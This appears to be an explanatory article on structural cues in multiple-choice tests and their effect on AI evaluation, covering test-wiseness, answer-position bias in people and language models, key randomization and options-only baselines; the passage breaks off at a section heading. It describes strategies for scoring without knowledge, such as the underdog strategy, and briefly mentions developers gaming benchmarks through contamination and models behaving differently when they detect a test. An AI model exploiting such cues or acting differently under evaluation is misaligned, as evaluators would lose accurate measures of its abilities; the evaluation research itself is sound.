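# Exploitable regularities in AI evaluations, and what randomization does about them

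## What is an exploitable regularity, and how do people use one to pass tests?

A structural regularity is a non-random feature of a test's construction that can help a test-taker guess the right answer, or earn a high mark, without the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, if the right answers happen to be longer on average than the wrong ones, a test-taker who picks up the pattern scores better without knowing more. Educational psychologists had described the problem by 1951 and ran the first experiment on it in 1964. It now matters for testing AI models, because many of their tests take the same form as school exams and because models can learn such patterns far more thoroughly than students do.

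Yang (2000), in *Effects of Test-Wiseness upon Performance on the Test of English*, gave 390 students in Shanghai a test that included a question about what Hermann Klavemann is best known for. The four options were that he developed all the musical scales of the Western world, composed every sonata of the Romantic era, translated all the Russian classics into English, or invented the safety pin. A student who has never heard of Klavemann can still choose the safety pin, because no one person could have done any of the other three things.

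A question like this, together with the rule for marking it, is an item. The question text is the stem, and the answers offered are the options. The correct option is the key, here the safety pin, and the wrong ones are distractors. The chance level is the probability of being right when picking uniformly at random, which is 0.25 with four options. The construct is the ability that the test's makers want to measure, such as knowledge of history in a history examination. Students with no knowledge of history can still get this item right, though only 38.7% chose the pin even when the instructions invited them to look for clues of this sort.

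### Test-wiseness

Millman, Bishop and Ebel gave the most quoted definition of test-wiseness in a 1965 article, describing it as "a subject's capacity to utilize characteristics and formats of the test" or of the test situation to get a high score. They added that it is logically independent of knowledge of the material being tested.

Their taxonomy, which Yang reprints, has two halves. The first covers strategies that work no matter who wrote the test. Some of these save time, such as working quickly and marking hard questions to return to later. Others prevent avoidable errors, such as misreading the directions. The rest are rules for guessing and forms of deductive reasoning, in which the test-taker eliminates options known to be wrong, notices that two options must both be right or both be wrong, or uses a fact from another item. The second half covers strategies that depend on the test's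 author or purpose. A test-taker can consider what the author probably had in mind and answer at the level of sophistication the author expects. The test-taker can also use the author's habits as cues, such as making the correct answer longer, qualifying it more carefully, putting it in the middle, or writing wrong options that do not fit the grammar of the stem.

Time management and careful reading only keep students from losing marks on material they know. Guessing, deduction and cue-reading earn them marks beyond what they know, which makes the score a less accurate measure of their knowledge.

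On a four-option question with no penalty for wrong answers, a blind guess scores a quarter of a mark on average and a blank scores zero. Some examiners deduct a third of a mark for each wrong answer, which reduces the average for a blind guess to zero (1/4 − (3/4 × 1/3) = 0). But a student who can rule out one option and guesses among the rest still gains 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/3) = 1/9 of a mark on average, and ruling out two raises that to 1/3. Many cues therefore raise a student's expected score even when they leave the correct answer uncertain.

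### The cues that authors leave

A test author can easily make length a cue by accident. An author who wants the correct answer to be beyond dispute adds conditions to it, which make it longer. Suppose a question asks why bread rises and offers "heat", "salt", "kneading" and "carbon dioxide that yeast gives off as it feeds on sugar". The last option stands out by its length, even to a reader who hasn't thought about bread.

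Absolute words such as "all", "never" and "must" usually mark a distractor, as they do in the Klavemann item, because sweeping statements are rarely true. The cue helps only people who take it as a sign that an option is wrong. Another of Yang's items is about what the US Supreme Court held in the Dartmouth College case, and three of its four options contain an absolute word. Only 13.6% of the students picked the option without one, well below the chance level, while 47.9% chose an option about what "all contracts" must be. Earlier studies of Chinese students had found the same preference for absolute statements.

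A word or idea in the question may reappear in the correct answer. When Yang's students were asked what the Flying Spider is known for, 64.4% chose its ability to glide through the air rather than camouflage, poison or large webs.

If two options mean the same thing, neither can be the single right answer, so a test-taker can eliminate both. When one item asks whether water, deuterium, H2O or silver conducts electricity best, this rules out water and H2O. If two options contradict each other, one of them is often the correct answer. Another item includes the options that the Proclamation of 1763 forbade colonists to settle certain land and that it encouraged them to, and a test-wise reader guesses between those two. In Yang's sample, 35.4% chose "all of the above", which would require the Proclamation to have done both.

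Absurd options can be ruled out with a little general knowledge. One question gives 1805 as the date of Wordsworth's *The Prelude*, and its options include one that mentions a Model T Ford and another that cites the influence of Hemingway. The Hemingway option is absurd only to someone who knows when he wrote, and 37.7% of the students chose it.

One item can also reveal the answer to another. In a reading test Yang examined, test takers must choose the year in which the Canadian birth rate reached its lowest postwar level from 1966, 1957, 1956 and 1951. The next item mentions declines in population growth after 1957, so anyone who reads both items can rule out the three earlier years without reading the passage. According to a survey Yang cites, 20% of the items in a national American achievement test had their answers elsewhere in the test.

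A less obvious cue is that the correct answer shares the most elements with the other options. *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties*, a study of a Spanish examination for doctors, includes this cue in its checklist. It arises because test writers often make wrong options by changing the correct one a feature at a time. In one example, the options are "before breakfast", "on a full stomach", "with meals" and "before going to bed". Two concern food, one concerns the time of day, and the correct answer, "before breakfast", is the only one that concerns both. Smith, the researcher who devised this example, found that adults who saw only the options of such items, without the questions, picked the correct answer more often than they would by chance.

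Test writers seldom know that they are leaving these clues. Carter (1986), in *Test‐Wiseness for Teachers and Students*, gave seventh-graders a test made of faulty items and found that they were quite good at working out the answers from the secondary clues. Teachers' comments suggested that they were unaware of providing any. Even the order of the options can be a clue. *The Position of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Test Items* (2021) examined 8,800 items from Chilean university entrance examinations and found the weakest distractors most often in last place, probably because test writers list wrong answers in the order they think of them.

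Most of these cues need some knowledge to work. A student must know that H2O is water before the pair cancels out. Two Canadian researchers, Rogers and Bateson, took this up in 1991 and split a test score into four parts:

total correct = known + cued + educated guesses + blind guesses

"Known" counts the items that the student could answer outright, which is all the test was meant to measure. "Cued" counts those where a cue combined with partial knowledge identified the correct answer, and "educated guesses" counts those where a cue ruled out some options and the student guessed correctly among the rest. On this account, test-wiseness makes partial knowledge more useful. Students who have both do better on flawed items than students who have only one.

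### How researchers measure the skill

To separate test-wiseness from knowledge, researchers write flawed items about things that no test-taker will have studied. Some invent the subject, as in the practice item in Yang's test, which asks about the advantages of using "slent", a made-up substance, in making steel. Test-takers can rule out two of the four options because they know steel is neither transparent nor rubbery. Gibb built the first such test in 1964, with 70 items of unfamiliar history, ten for each of seven cues. The 101 undergraduates he trained in the cues scored significantly higher than the 92 he left untrained, so people can learn the skill from instruction.

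In *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students*, Harvill (1985) wrote two parallel 24-item tests with medical content, each with four items for each of six cues. Thirty-nine entering medical students averaged 64.1% on one form and 65.7% on the other. Their scores on the two forms had a correlation of 0.68, which is reasonably high for such short tests, although the sample was small. Nursing and medical students who then received specific instruction in test-taking made significant gains.

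Yang's test has 26 items covering five cues. On the items for two of these cues, similar options and opposite options, Yang gave a point for either of two answers, because the cue only narrows the choice to two. Blind guessing therefore earns half the points on those items and a quarter on the rest.

| Cue | Items | Mean score of 390 students | Expected from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd options | 6 | 3.02 | 1.50 |
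| Similar options | 6 | 4.01 | 3.00 |
| Opposite options | 6 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Overlap between stem and key | 5 | 2.23 | 1.25 |
| Absolute words | 3 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Yang concludes that about 70% or more of the students could use the first three cues, but that overstates their ability with opposite options. The thesis calculates the chance level for that cue as if only one option earned the point, and the students scored barely above the correct chance level. Overall, the students used some cues well but could barely use others.

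Studies differ on whether test-wiseness is one general skill or a set of separate tricks. Diamond and Evans tested 95 sixth-graders on five cues in 1972 and found correlations between the cues of only 0.02 to 0.33, which suggests separate tricks. Yang's five subtests correlate even more weakly, at 0.01 to 0.21. Neither result settles the question, because scores on a subtest of three to six items, with people partly guessing, are mostly noise, and noisy measures correlate weakly even if they reflect the same skill. A later analysis of 173 undergraduates fitted two groups of cues whose underlying factors correlated at 0.72, which is much closer to a single skill. Crehan, Slakter and Koehler (1974), in *Longitudinal Studies of Test-Wiseness*, tested 539 pupils twice, two years apart, and found test-wiseness to be stable. Test-wiseness is probably a set of related tricks that people pick up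 separately and then keep. *Constructing a New Theoretical Framework for Test Wiseness* (Nguyen, 2003) reports that researchers have defined and measured test-wiseness inconsistently, so comparisons between these studies need caution.

Yang's main study looked for such cues in a professionally made examination, the TOEFL, the English test that many North American universities require of foreign applicants. The same 390 students, all on a TOEFL preparation course, took a practice paper that had been a live test in August 1995. Two judges tried to answer the listening and reading items from the options alone and flagged those where educated guessing worked. Yang then checked each flag against the students' pattern of answers. Both checks indicated a usable cue in 24 of the 50 listening items (48%) and 32 of the 50 reading items (64%). Students averaged 69.6% on the flagged listening items and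 62.5% on the others. In reading, they averaged 80.4% and 76.1%.

Test-wiseness may not explain those gaps. If cues produced them, scores on the test of test-wiseness should have predicted success on the flagged items better than on the clean ones. They predicted both about equally, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.30 in listening and 0.38 and 0.34 in reading. Yang also interviewed 23 test-wise and 17 test-naive students about 22 of the TOEFL items. The test-wise group led by ten points or more on 15 of them, including five of the eight that had no cue. These students probably knew more English too, and the flagged items may have been easier. Of the 56 flagged items, 36 were flagged for an absurd option, and spotting one often takes some English. So the 48% and 64% are the shares of items that offered a cue, and they don't measure how many marks the cues were worth.

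Rogers and Bateson found a larger gap on school-leaving examinations in British Columbia. Between 43% and 80% of the items in six subjects were susceptible, and students scored 9.2 to 18.4 percentage points higher on those than on the rest. The same doubt applies, since nobody compared each flawed item with a clean version of it.

### What flawed items do to pass rates

Downing (2005), in *The effects of violating standard item writing principles on tests and students*, found that badly written items lowered the pass rate overall, rather than letting too many people through. Three raters who had not seen the results classified the items on four basic science examinations for first- and second-year medical students as standard or flawed. Between 36% and 65% of the items on each examination were flawed, and these were up to 15 percentage points harder than standard items on the same construct.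 When scored only on the standard items, 646 students (53%) passed, compared with 575 (47%) when scored only on the flawed items. The gap in pass rates varied widely, from −1 to 35 percentage points, with a median of 3.5.

The explanation is that "flawed" covers two opposite faults. *Constructing Written Test Questions For the Basic and Clinical Sciences* (2020), the question-writing guide of the US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), distinguishes flaws that add irrelevant difficulty, such as vague terms or a negatively phrased question, from flaws that give shrewd test-takers clues to the answer. Rush, Rankin and White (2016) also note, in *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, that breaking the usual guidelines can make an item easier or harder than its author intended. Flaws that add difficulty seem to dominate in some examinations.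 When Measurement Research Associates rescored real candidates' answers with an arbitrary pass mark of 65%, 37% passed on the flawed items and 71% on the unflawed ones. The firm advised dropping negative stems and multiple true/false items.

Averaging over both faults can hide the cues completely. An exam might confuse as many students as it helps and produce an ordinary pass rate, even though the wrong people pass. The usual quality statistics won't reveal the problem either. Downing found that the flaws had little effect on the reliability of the scores; a regularity that helps the same people every time produces consistent scores.

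### What carries over to AI models

The cues are in the text of the items, so they are available to both people and language models. A model with broad general knowledge should be good at ruling out absurd options, and the evidence that cues amplify partial knowledge suggests that more capable models will exploit them more. Findings about pacing and nerves apply less well to models. Effect sizes measured in people do not apply at all, so later sections use effect sizes from experiments on models.

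Models differ greatly from students in how much they practise and how long they remember. A student on a preparation course works through some old papers and learns a few rules of thumb. A developer can tune a model on thousands of items from the same source, adjusting it each time towards the answer key, which strengthens whatever predicts the key. The model may end up using a correlation too faint for any person to notice, even if nobody intended it to. Students also forget most of an examination within weeks. When test items or answers reach a model's training data, which evaluators call contamination, they can stay in the model and in every copy of it.

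The incentives also differ, because it is the developer who profits from a high score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, calls contamination rational behaviour for a developer whose market value depends on its leaderboard position. The chapter also gives an example in which no model takes a test. Scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades AI companies on what they disclose, jumped after its first release, and the chapter attributes this to companies having learned which indicators counted.

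Evaluators of AI can use randomization more easily than examiners of students can. They can give a model the same item a thousand times with the options in different orders, and if the model keeps no record between runs, earlier attempts do not affect later ones. A student would remember the earlier attempts. For AI evaluators, deciding what to randomize is harder than carrying out the randomization.

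### Construct, generating distribution and item set

The Stanford chapter distinguishes the construct from a distribution and an item set. A distribution is a way of generating tasks that the evaluator accepts as a measure of the construct. An item set is one finite sample from that distribution. For the TOEFL, the construct is proficiency in English, the distribution is the publisher's process for writing and selecting items, and the item set is the test paper a candidate receives. One construct can have many distributions. GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and FrontierMath, a collection of very hard math problems, are both presented as measures of mathematical ability.

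The construct is always wider than any distribution that stands in for it. The chapter writes what the evaluator cares about as

u(θ) = Σ μ(f) · f(θ)

where f(θ) is the score of model θ on task f, μ(f) is how much that task matters in real use, and the sum runs over all possible tasks. A test averages over tasks drawn from its own distribution instead, and that distribution leans towards tasks that are easy to write and easy to mark. A developer who trains for the test's distribution can raise the score and leave u(θ) where it was.

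An evaluator can vary or hide the item set, vary or hide the process that generates it, or leave both fixed and public. Which of these helps depends on the cue, because randomizing something removes only the cues that depend on it. In the Klavemann item, for example, shuffling the options at random makes position useless for finding the correct answer, "safety pin", but "all" and "every" move with the distractors and still give them away. Replacing the item with a new one by the same author makes a memorized answer useless, but a test-taker who distrusts sweeping statements still has an advantage. To remove the cue of sweeping wording, someone has to change how the distractors are written.

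A channel is one route by which a regularity can raise a score or change behaviour on a test. These are the ones that matter for AI models:

- The key sits in some positions more often than in others, and a model may favour certain positions whatever they contain.
- The options differ in wording or plausibility, so a model can find the key without the stem.
- Items or their answers reach the training data, and the model recalls what it should have worked out.
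- New versions of a question keep the structure of the old one, so a solution learned for one version fits them all.
- The program that marks the work checks less than the task requires, and an agent can satisfy the check without doing the task.
- The same items return in sitting after sitting, until a secret pool of questions is no longer secret.
- Developers learn what kind of question to expect and train for that kind alone.
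- Features of the test distinguish it from ordinary use, and a model that picks them up may behave differently while under test.

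## Does it matter where the right answer sits?

The position of the right answer matters when a test-taker can predict it, or happens to favour the positions where it often appears. Test writers put the right answer in the middle too often, and the testing agencies that corrected this created a new pattern for students to exploit. Many language models favour certain positions whatever the options contain. Placing the right answer at random solves both problems on average, though a single random order leaves some noise in a model's score.

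### Middle bias and the balanced key

Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003), in *Guess where*, found that people who write a single multiple-choice question favor middle positions over end positions for the right answer by up to three or four to one. People who answer such questions look for it in the same places. To measure test-takers' preference in real examinations, Attali and Bar-Hillel looked at wrong answers, because the question's author chooses the position of the right one. In a typical four-option test, about 55% of wrong answers were in the two middle positions. Questions with the right answer in the middle were also easier and separated strong students from weak ones less well.

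According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice*, Bar-Hillel's explanation is that people avoid conspicuous places, such as the ends of a list, when they are hiding or seeking something. The preference can reverse when nobody is hiding anything. For example, Bar-Hillel (2015) points out in *Position Effects in Choice from Simultaneous Displays* that dishes at the top or bottom of a restaurant menu have an advantage.

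The usual remedy for middle bias is key balancing, or rearranging the options until the correct answer appears in each position about equally often. Haladyna and Downing surveyed 46 textbooks and similar sources in 1989, and 37 of the 38 that discussed balancing recommended it. In key randomization, by contrast, the test's makers draw each correct position at random and accept the result.

Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002), in *Seek Whence*, published the rules that Israel's National Institute for Testing and Evaluation had used in secret for its university entrance test. In a section of 25 four-option questions:

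- each position held the key at least four times and at most nine times;
- the key never sat in the same position more than three times in a row;
- no stretch of about a dozen questions lacked a position altogether.

Staff also kept a few short runs so that the key would look random, but truly random keys seldom look like this. Of the 100,000 random keys that Bar-Hillel and Attali simulated, only about 17% would have passed.

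The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which makes the SAT, the American university entrance test, did not publish its policy. Bar-Hillel and Attali inferred it from the answer keys of ten real SATs, which had 1,280 questions in total. They counted runs of consecutive questions with the correct answer in the same position.

| Length of run | Observed in ten SATs | Expected from random placement |
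|---|---|---|
| 1 | 916 | 828 |
| 2 | 152 | 162 |
| 3 | 20 | 32 |
| 4 or more | 0 | about 7 |

Among the five-option questions, the correct answer was in the same position as the previous one 16% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. All 30 short sections, with 10 to 15 questions each, had a correct answer in every position at least once. A random key for a section of ten five-option questions would leave out at least one position about half the time. Linda Cook of ETS had confirmed the practice in April 2000, when she commented on an early version of the paper.

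### The underdog strategy

A balanced key gives a student information about the questions they cannot answer. If a position has come up too seldom among the questions they know, it probably comes up more often among the rest. Bar-Hillel and Attali's "underdog" strategy uses this in four steps:

1. Answer every question in the section that you can.
2. Count how often each position appears among your answers.
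3. Find the position with the lowest count, which is the underdog. If there is a tie, take any of the tied positions.
4. Give that position as the answer to every remaining question.

Suppose a student taking the old Israeli test knows 20 of the 25 answers in a section, and only two of those 20 are D. The rules required at least four Ds, so at least two of the five remaining answers must be D. Answering D to all five earns at least two marks, compared with an average of 1.25 from random guessing.

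Bar-Hillel and Attali simulated 10,000 test-takers at each of nine levels of knowledge, all taking the ten real SATs. In the verbal sections, where blind guessing succeeds 20% of the time, the strategy raised the success rate of guesses to 32% for test-takers who knew 90% of the answers and to 21% for those who knew 10%. Test-takers who knew more guessed more accurately because they knew the positions of more correct answers, but they had fewer questions left to guess. On the SAT's scale of 200 to 800, the gain was between 10 and 16 points at every level of knowledge, which is small but about 50% more than the estimated effect of coaching on verbal scores.

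The simulated test-takers had no false beliefs, so every answer they counted in the second step was correct. Real students would sometimes count wrong answers and gain less. Some do seem to have used the idea. A mathematics professor told Bar-Hillel and Attali that he had once used a version of it to score a perfect 800 on the quantitative SAT without knowing every answer. Bar-Hillel and Attali also tried strategies based on the lack of long runs, such as never guessing the same position as a neighbouring answer. These beat chance by less than the underdog strategy did.

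### Why nobody can beat a randomized key

Suppose that a guesser picks slot j with probability q_j, and that the key is in slot j with probability g_j. If the guess does not depend on where the key is, the chance of being right is

P(correct) = Σ q_j · g_j

where the sum runs over the slots. With k options and a randomized key, every g_j is 1/k. The q_j add up to one, so P(correct) is 1/k whatever they are. A student who always picks C has the same expected score as one who rolls a die or one who follows a hunch about patterns.

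A balanced key also has g_j = 1/k for every slot before the test begins. But once a student has answered some questions, the g_j for the remaining questions are no longer equal, and the underdog strategy picks the slot with the largest. In a randomized key they stay equal because each draw is independent. A long randomized key will also use each slot about equally often, but expecting an underused slot to catch up is then the gambler's fallacy.

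The formula is symmetrical, so if students guess uniformly (every q_j is 1/k), P(correct) is 1/k wherever the test's author puts the keys. Random placement and random guessing therefore form a game-theoretic equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. A randomized key protects the test however students guess, even if they know the policy, whereas balancing works only while students do not know about it or do not use it. *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests* (Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali, 2004) calls balancing "irrational" because a better alternative is available. The Israeli institute switched to randomization in 1999 because of this research.

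Haladyna defended balancing in a 1994 guide to writing test items, arguing that an uneven key might let strong students spot patterns and that weak students who kept choosing C might score well by luck. Bar-Hillel and Attali accept this for keys in which test writers placed the answers themselves and put too many in the middle. But any pattern in a randomized key arises by chance and doesn't help predict the next answer, and always choosing C gives no better odds than any other way of guessing.

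Test makers also worry that students will abandon a right answer because it would be the fifth B in a row. People do expect positions to alternate. Bar-Hillel and Attali showed 141 students the position of the answer to one question and asked them to guess the position of the next, with no options to read. Only 12 chose the same position, compared with about 35 expected by chance. But people taking a real exam seem too busy with the questions to care. When the two researchers rearranged two sections of the Israeli test so that the first seven answers were all B, they found no sign that examinees avoided B as the run went on. The sections had 278 and 235 takers, so the researchers could have missed a drop of a few percentage points on a single question. Even if there is such a drop, telling students that the key is random seems better than giving them a pattern to exploit.

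### Position habits in language models

Models that write multiple-choice questions place correct answers unevenly too. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Llama models favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B, and Gemini models favoured B and C, while almost all of them underused D. Evaluators should randomize the answer positions in tests written by models, just as in tests written by people.

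Many models have a position habit, a tendency to pick certain answer slots whatever those slots contain. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The model is asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical, in that order. It answers A, which is correct. But it still answers A when the options are rotated to put "electrical", "solar" or "light" there. An evaluator who used only the original order would credit the model with knowing the answer.

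Ok and colleagues tested 41 models whose weights are public. On tests with at least three options, accuracy varied by 16.7 percentage points on average depending on which letter was assigned all the correct answers. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, lowered the accuracy of Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, from 67.0% to 53.3% by moving the correct answers to the positions it was least inclined to choose.

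Ok and colleagues found that reordering the options changed a model's answer mainly on items where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. Less accurate models changed their answers far more often, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and the share of items affected.

Researchers disagree about why models favour some answer options. Zheng and colleagues studied 20 models in 2024 and attributed the preference mainly to token bias, meaning that a model gives extra probability to a symbol such as "A" wherever it appears. Another explanation is that models prefer a position, such as the last, whatever its label. A test that always lists the labels in the same order cannot distinguish the two. For example, a question-answering system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose D for 22 of 50 questions, but D was also the last option. Ok and colleagues found that when a model's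 answer changes, it tends to move to a letter the model favours overall. Their tests always put A first and, with four options, D last, so this finding fits both explanations.

Changing the labels separates the effect of an option's slot from the effect of its label. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, relabelled the options of 400 items from a Ukrainian examination for judges and hid the questions, so that the model saw only the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first slot 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits, so its avoidance of that slot has little to do with the letter A. Its preference for the last slot did depend on the labels, at 41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0% respectively. In this model, the slot matters most and the label adds to the effect. Amazon's Nova Pro also chose the first slot at a fairly steady rate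 under all three sets of labels. Two models are too few to overturn the token explanation for the older models that Zheng and colleagues studied.

The position of the right answer matters much less for models that reason before answering. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight such models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, with the answer options in their original order and again with them shuffled. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with the original order and 98.7% with the shuffled one. The largest change was in a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which went from 56.7% to 57.5%. No other model's score moved by more than 0.3 points.

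Similar scores on both versions are only weak evidence that a model has no preferred letter, because a model that always answered A would also score about the same on both if the original key used each letter about equally often. How often the models chose each letter is better evidence. Ku found no significant preference for any letter, even in the two small models, which got around 40% of the questions wrong and so had plenty of room to show one. Reordering did change whether these two models were right on 25–30% of items, about equally in both directions. That looks like ordinary inconsistency, since they gave the same answer five times out of five on fewer than half of the questions.

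Ok and colleagues gave newer models 535 items from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and compared how often their answers changed when the options were reordered and when the question was repeated in the same order. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol changed its answer on 1.6% of items after reordering and 1.7% after repetition. The figures for gpt-5.6-terra were 6.7% and 6.2%. Only gpt-6-luna clearly changed its answer more often after reordering, at 21.0% against 16.8%. None of the three had a detectable preference for any position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar advantage for reasoning models in a different task, finding information among several documents.

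When the question is hidden, some recent models again strongly favor certain answer positions. In Ovcharov's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose B 59% of the time and A 2%. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length, chose D 35% of the time and A 12%. GPT-5.6 chose each position 22% to 27% of the time. The best models of 2026 show little position bias on questions they can answer, but evaluators should still check for it on tests hard enough to make a model guess.

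### Separating habit from knowledge

The formula for a guesser's score can also correct for a model's habit of favoring certain slots. The evaluator records how often the model picks each slot (q_j) and how often the correct answer is there (g_j). The sum of the products q_j g_j is the score the model would get if it picked slots at the same rates but ignored the content of the options. Any excess over that sum comes from the content.

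Ovcharov applied this correction to 8,128 items from the judges' examination, again with the questions hidden. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.292, above the chance level of 0.25, so it may have recognised some correct answers.

| Slot | Model picks it (q) | Key is there (g) | q × g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.290 | 0.267 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.245 | 0.000 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.241 | 0.017 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.223 | 0.002 |

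The products add up to 0.286, or 0.287 with unrounded rates, so the model's excess is 0.292 − 0.287 = 0.005. The model answered A to nearly every question on a test where A was correct too often.

A habit of favoring one letter can also lower a score. Sonnet 4.6 picked D 42% of the time on the same items, though D was the correct answer least often. Picking letters at the same rates regardless of the question would have scored 0.238, below the 0.25 expected by chance. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.320, which is about 0.08 above that baseline but only 0.07 above chance.

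The correction is approximate. A model that reads the options picks each slot partly because the correct answer is there, so its pick rates reflect its knowledge as well as its habit. This matters little when the correct answers are spread almost evenly across the slots. For example, a model that got every item right would pick each slot as often as it held the correct answer, and the formula would give it a habit score of 0.252, almost the same as chance.

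Forced placement avoids the problem by presenting every item four times, with the key in a different slot each time. If a model ignores the content, its accuracy with the key in slot j is q_j, the rate at which it picks that slot. The four rates add up to one, so the model's mean accuracy is 0.25, however strongly it favors some slots. A model that always found the key would have a mean accuracy of 1.

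Ovcharov ran this test on 400 items with the questions hidden.

| Model | Gap between best and worst slot | Sum of the four accuracies | Mean | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 0.180 | 1.085 | 0.271 | 0.239 to 0.304 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.528 | 1.427 | 0.357 | 0.325 to 0.389 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.085 | 2.009 | 0.502 | 0.461 to 0.542 |

Sonnet 4.6 was right 12.2% of the time with the key at A and 65.0% of the time with the key at D. An evaluator who tried only one of those placements would have badly misjudged the model. The sum of 1.427 shows that it also used the content. GPT-5.6 had almost no habit and used the content far more. Nova Pro had a moderate habit, and its mean is compatible with chance. The strength of a model's habit is therefore a poor guide to how much it can work out from the options alone, the subject of the next section.

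### What shuffling achieves and what it costs

Drawing a fresh random order for each item sets every g_j to 1/k, so any positional habit scores at chance on average, even if the evaluator doesn't know what the habit is. Shuffling removes the link between the habit and the answer key, but it doesn't remove the habit itself. When Jeong and colleagues shuffled the options, Claude 3 Haiku's choices became more even across the slots but kept some of their skew.

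Jeong and colleagues propose to go further by putting the correct answer more often in the slots that a model tends to avoid. This risks overcorrecting. Suppose a model picks the four slots with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the evaluator places correct answers in proportion to the reciprocals of those numbers. That model's blind guesses would then be right only 19% of the time, compared with 25% for a model with no slot preference. Uniform placement already gives every guesser 25%. The proposal would also give each model a different version of the test.

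One shuffle leaves noise, because a model may be lucky or unlucky in the orders it gets. Let p_i be the share of possible orders in which the model answers item i correctly. With one random order for each of N items, the standard deviation of the score due to order alone is

√(Σ p_i(1 − p_i)) / N

Suppose a test has 500 items, and a model answers 150 of them correctly in only half of the possible option orders. If the options are shuffled at random for each item, the standard deviation of the model's score is √(150 × 0.25) / 500, or 1.2 percentage points. Two models whose real scores are one percentage point apart could easily swap ranks. In tests by Ok and colleagues, 15.4% of model pairs changed rank depending on the order of the options.

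To remove this noise completely, an evaluator would have to ask each four-option item in all 24 orders, which takes 24 calls per item. But four rotations are enough to put every option in every slot once, so a model that always picks the same slot is right in exactly one of the four rotations. With ten options, rotation takes ten calls per item, while using every order would take more than 3.6 million.

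Ok and colleagues also tested corrections that need less computation. One uses 5% of the items to estimate how much probability the model gives each letter regardless of content, then divides the model's probabilities on the other items by that estimate. Another presents each item with its options in one order and then in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities for each option, and picks the option with the largest product. Both need access to the model's probabilities.

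| Correction | Range of accuracy across key positions (points) | Pairs of models that change rank | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4% | 0 |
| Divide out letter preference | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 |
| Combine with reverse order | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 |
| Both | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 |

When a question's options are rotated through every slot, a model that keeps choosing the same option picks each slot once, so only questions on which its choice changes can make its picks uneven. Ok and colleagues prove that the overall unevenness, measured as a standard deviation across slots, equals the share of questions on which the choice changes multiplied by the unevenness of the picks on those questions. Dividing out the model's letter preference mostly reduces the unevenness on those questions. Combining two orders mostly reduces their share, although about two in five of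 the answers it stabilises are wrong.

An evaluator who asks a question in several orders can average the scores or let the model's answers vote. Averaging estimates how well the model does on a single attempt, which is usually what a benchmark claims to report, while voting changes the system under test. *PageRecall* asked each question in three orders and took the majority answer, which raised accuracy on its development questions from 85.4% to 90.2%. That was a reasonable way to improve a product, though the gain came from only two questions.

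The argument against balancing is weaker for models than for students. The underdog strategy works only if the test-taker can see many items at once or go back to earlier ones. Evaluators often send each item as a separate call, as Ku did, and a model that keeps no record between calls has no answers to count. A balanced key is then as safe as a random one, and it removes the luck of an uneven draw. If the whole test goes into a single prompt, or an agent works through it with notes, the strategy can work again and the key should be random.

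Even when the order of the options is controlled, other parts of the layout can affect results. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models on questions about images and rotated the options to cancel out position. They then varied the labels and punctuation in 48 ways that left the meaning unchanged, such as writing "(a)" instead of "A." The models still changed rank often, and one went from second-last to first on one test.

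## How much can a model score from the answer options alone?

The strongest models of 2026 can correctly answer about half the items on some four-option tests without seeing the questions, but they score no better than chance on others. The difference comes mainly from how the options are written, which shuffling cannot change. Researchers measure this with the options-only condition, in which a model sees each item's options but not its stem.

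### The hypothesis-only test

The method comes from research on language inference. In that task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. To build SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, paid workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each photo caption. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of them correctly, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label.

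The workers' habits explain most of this. To contradict a caption, they often wrote "nobody" or said that someone was sleeping. Many of the photos showed dogs, so they also contradicted captions by mentioning cats. To write something that might be true, they often added a reason, which made the sentence longer. More sophisticated models also relied on the patterns these habits produced. One scored 86.5% on the whole test but only 72.7% on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

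Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found the problem in six of ten data sets. They also raised a difficulty that still divides researchers. A model can judge a hypothesis without seeing the premise by using either knowledge about the world or the quirks of one data set, and only the first is arguably part of understanding language.

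### Multiple choice without the question

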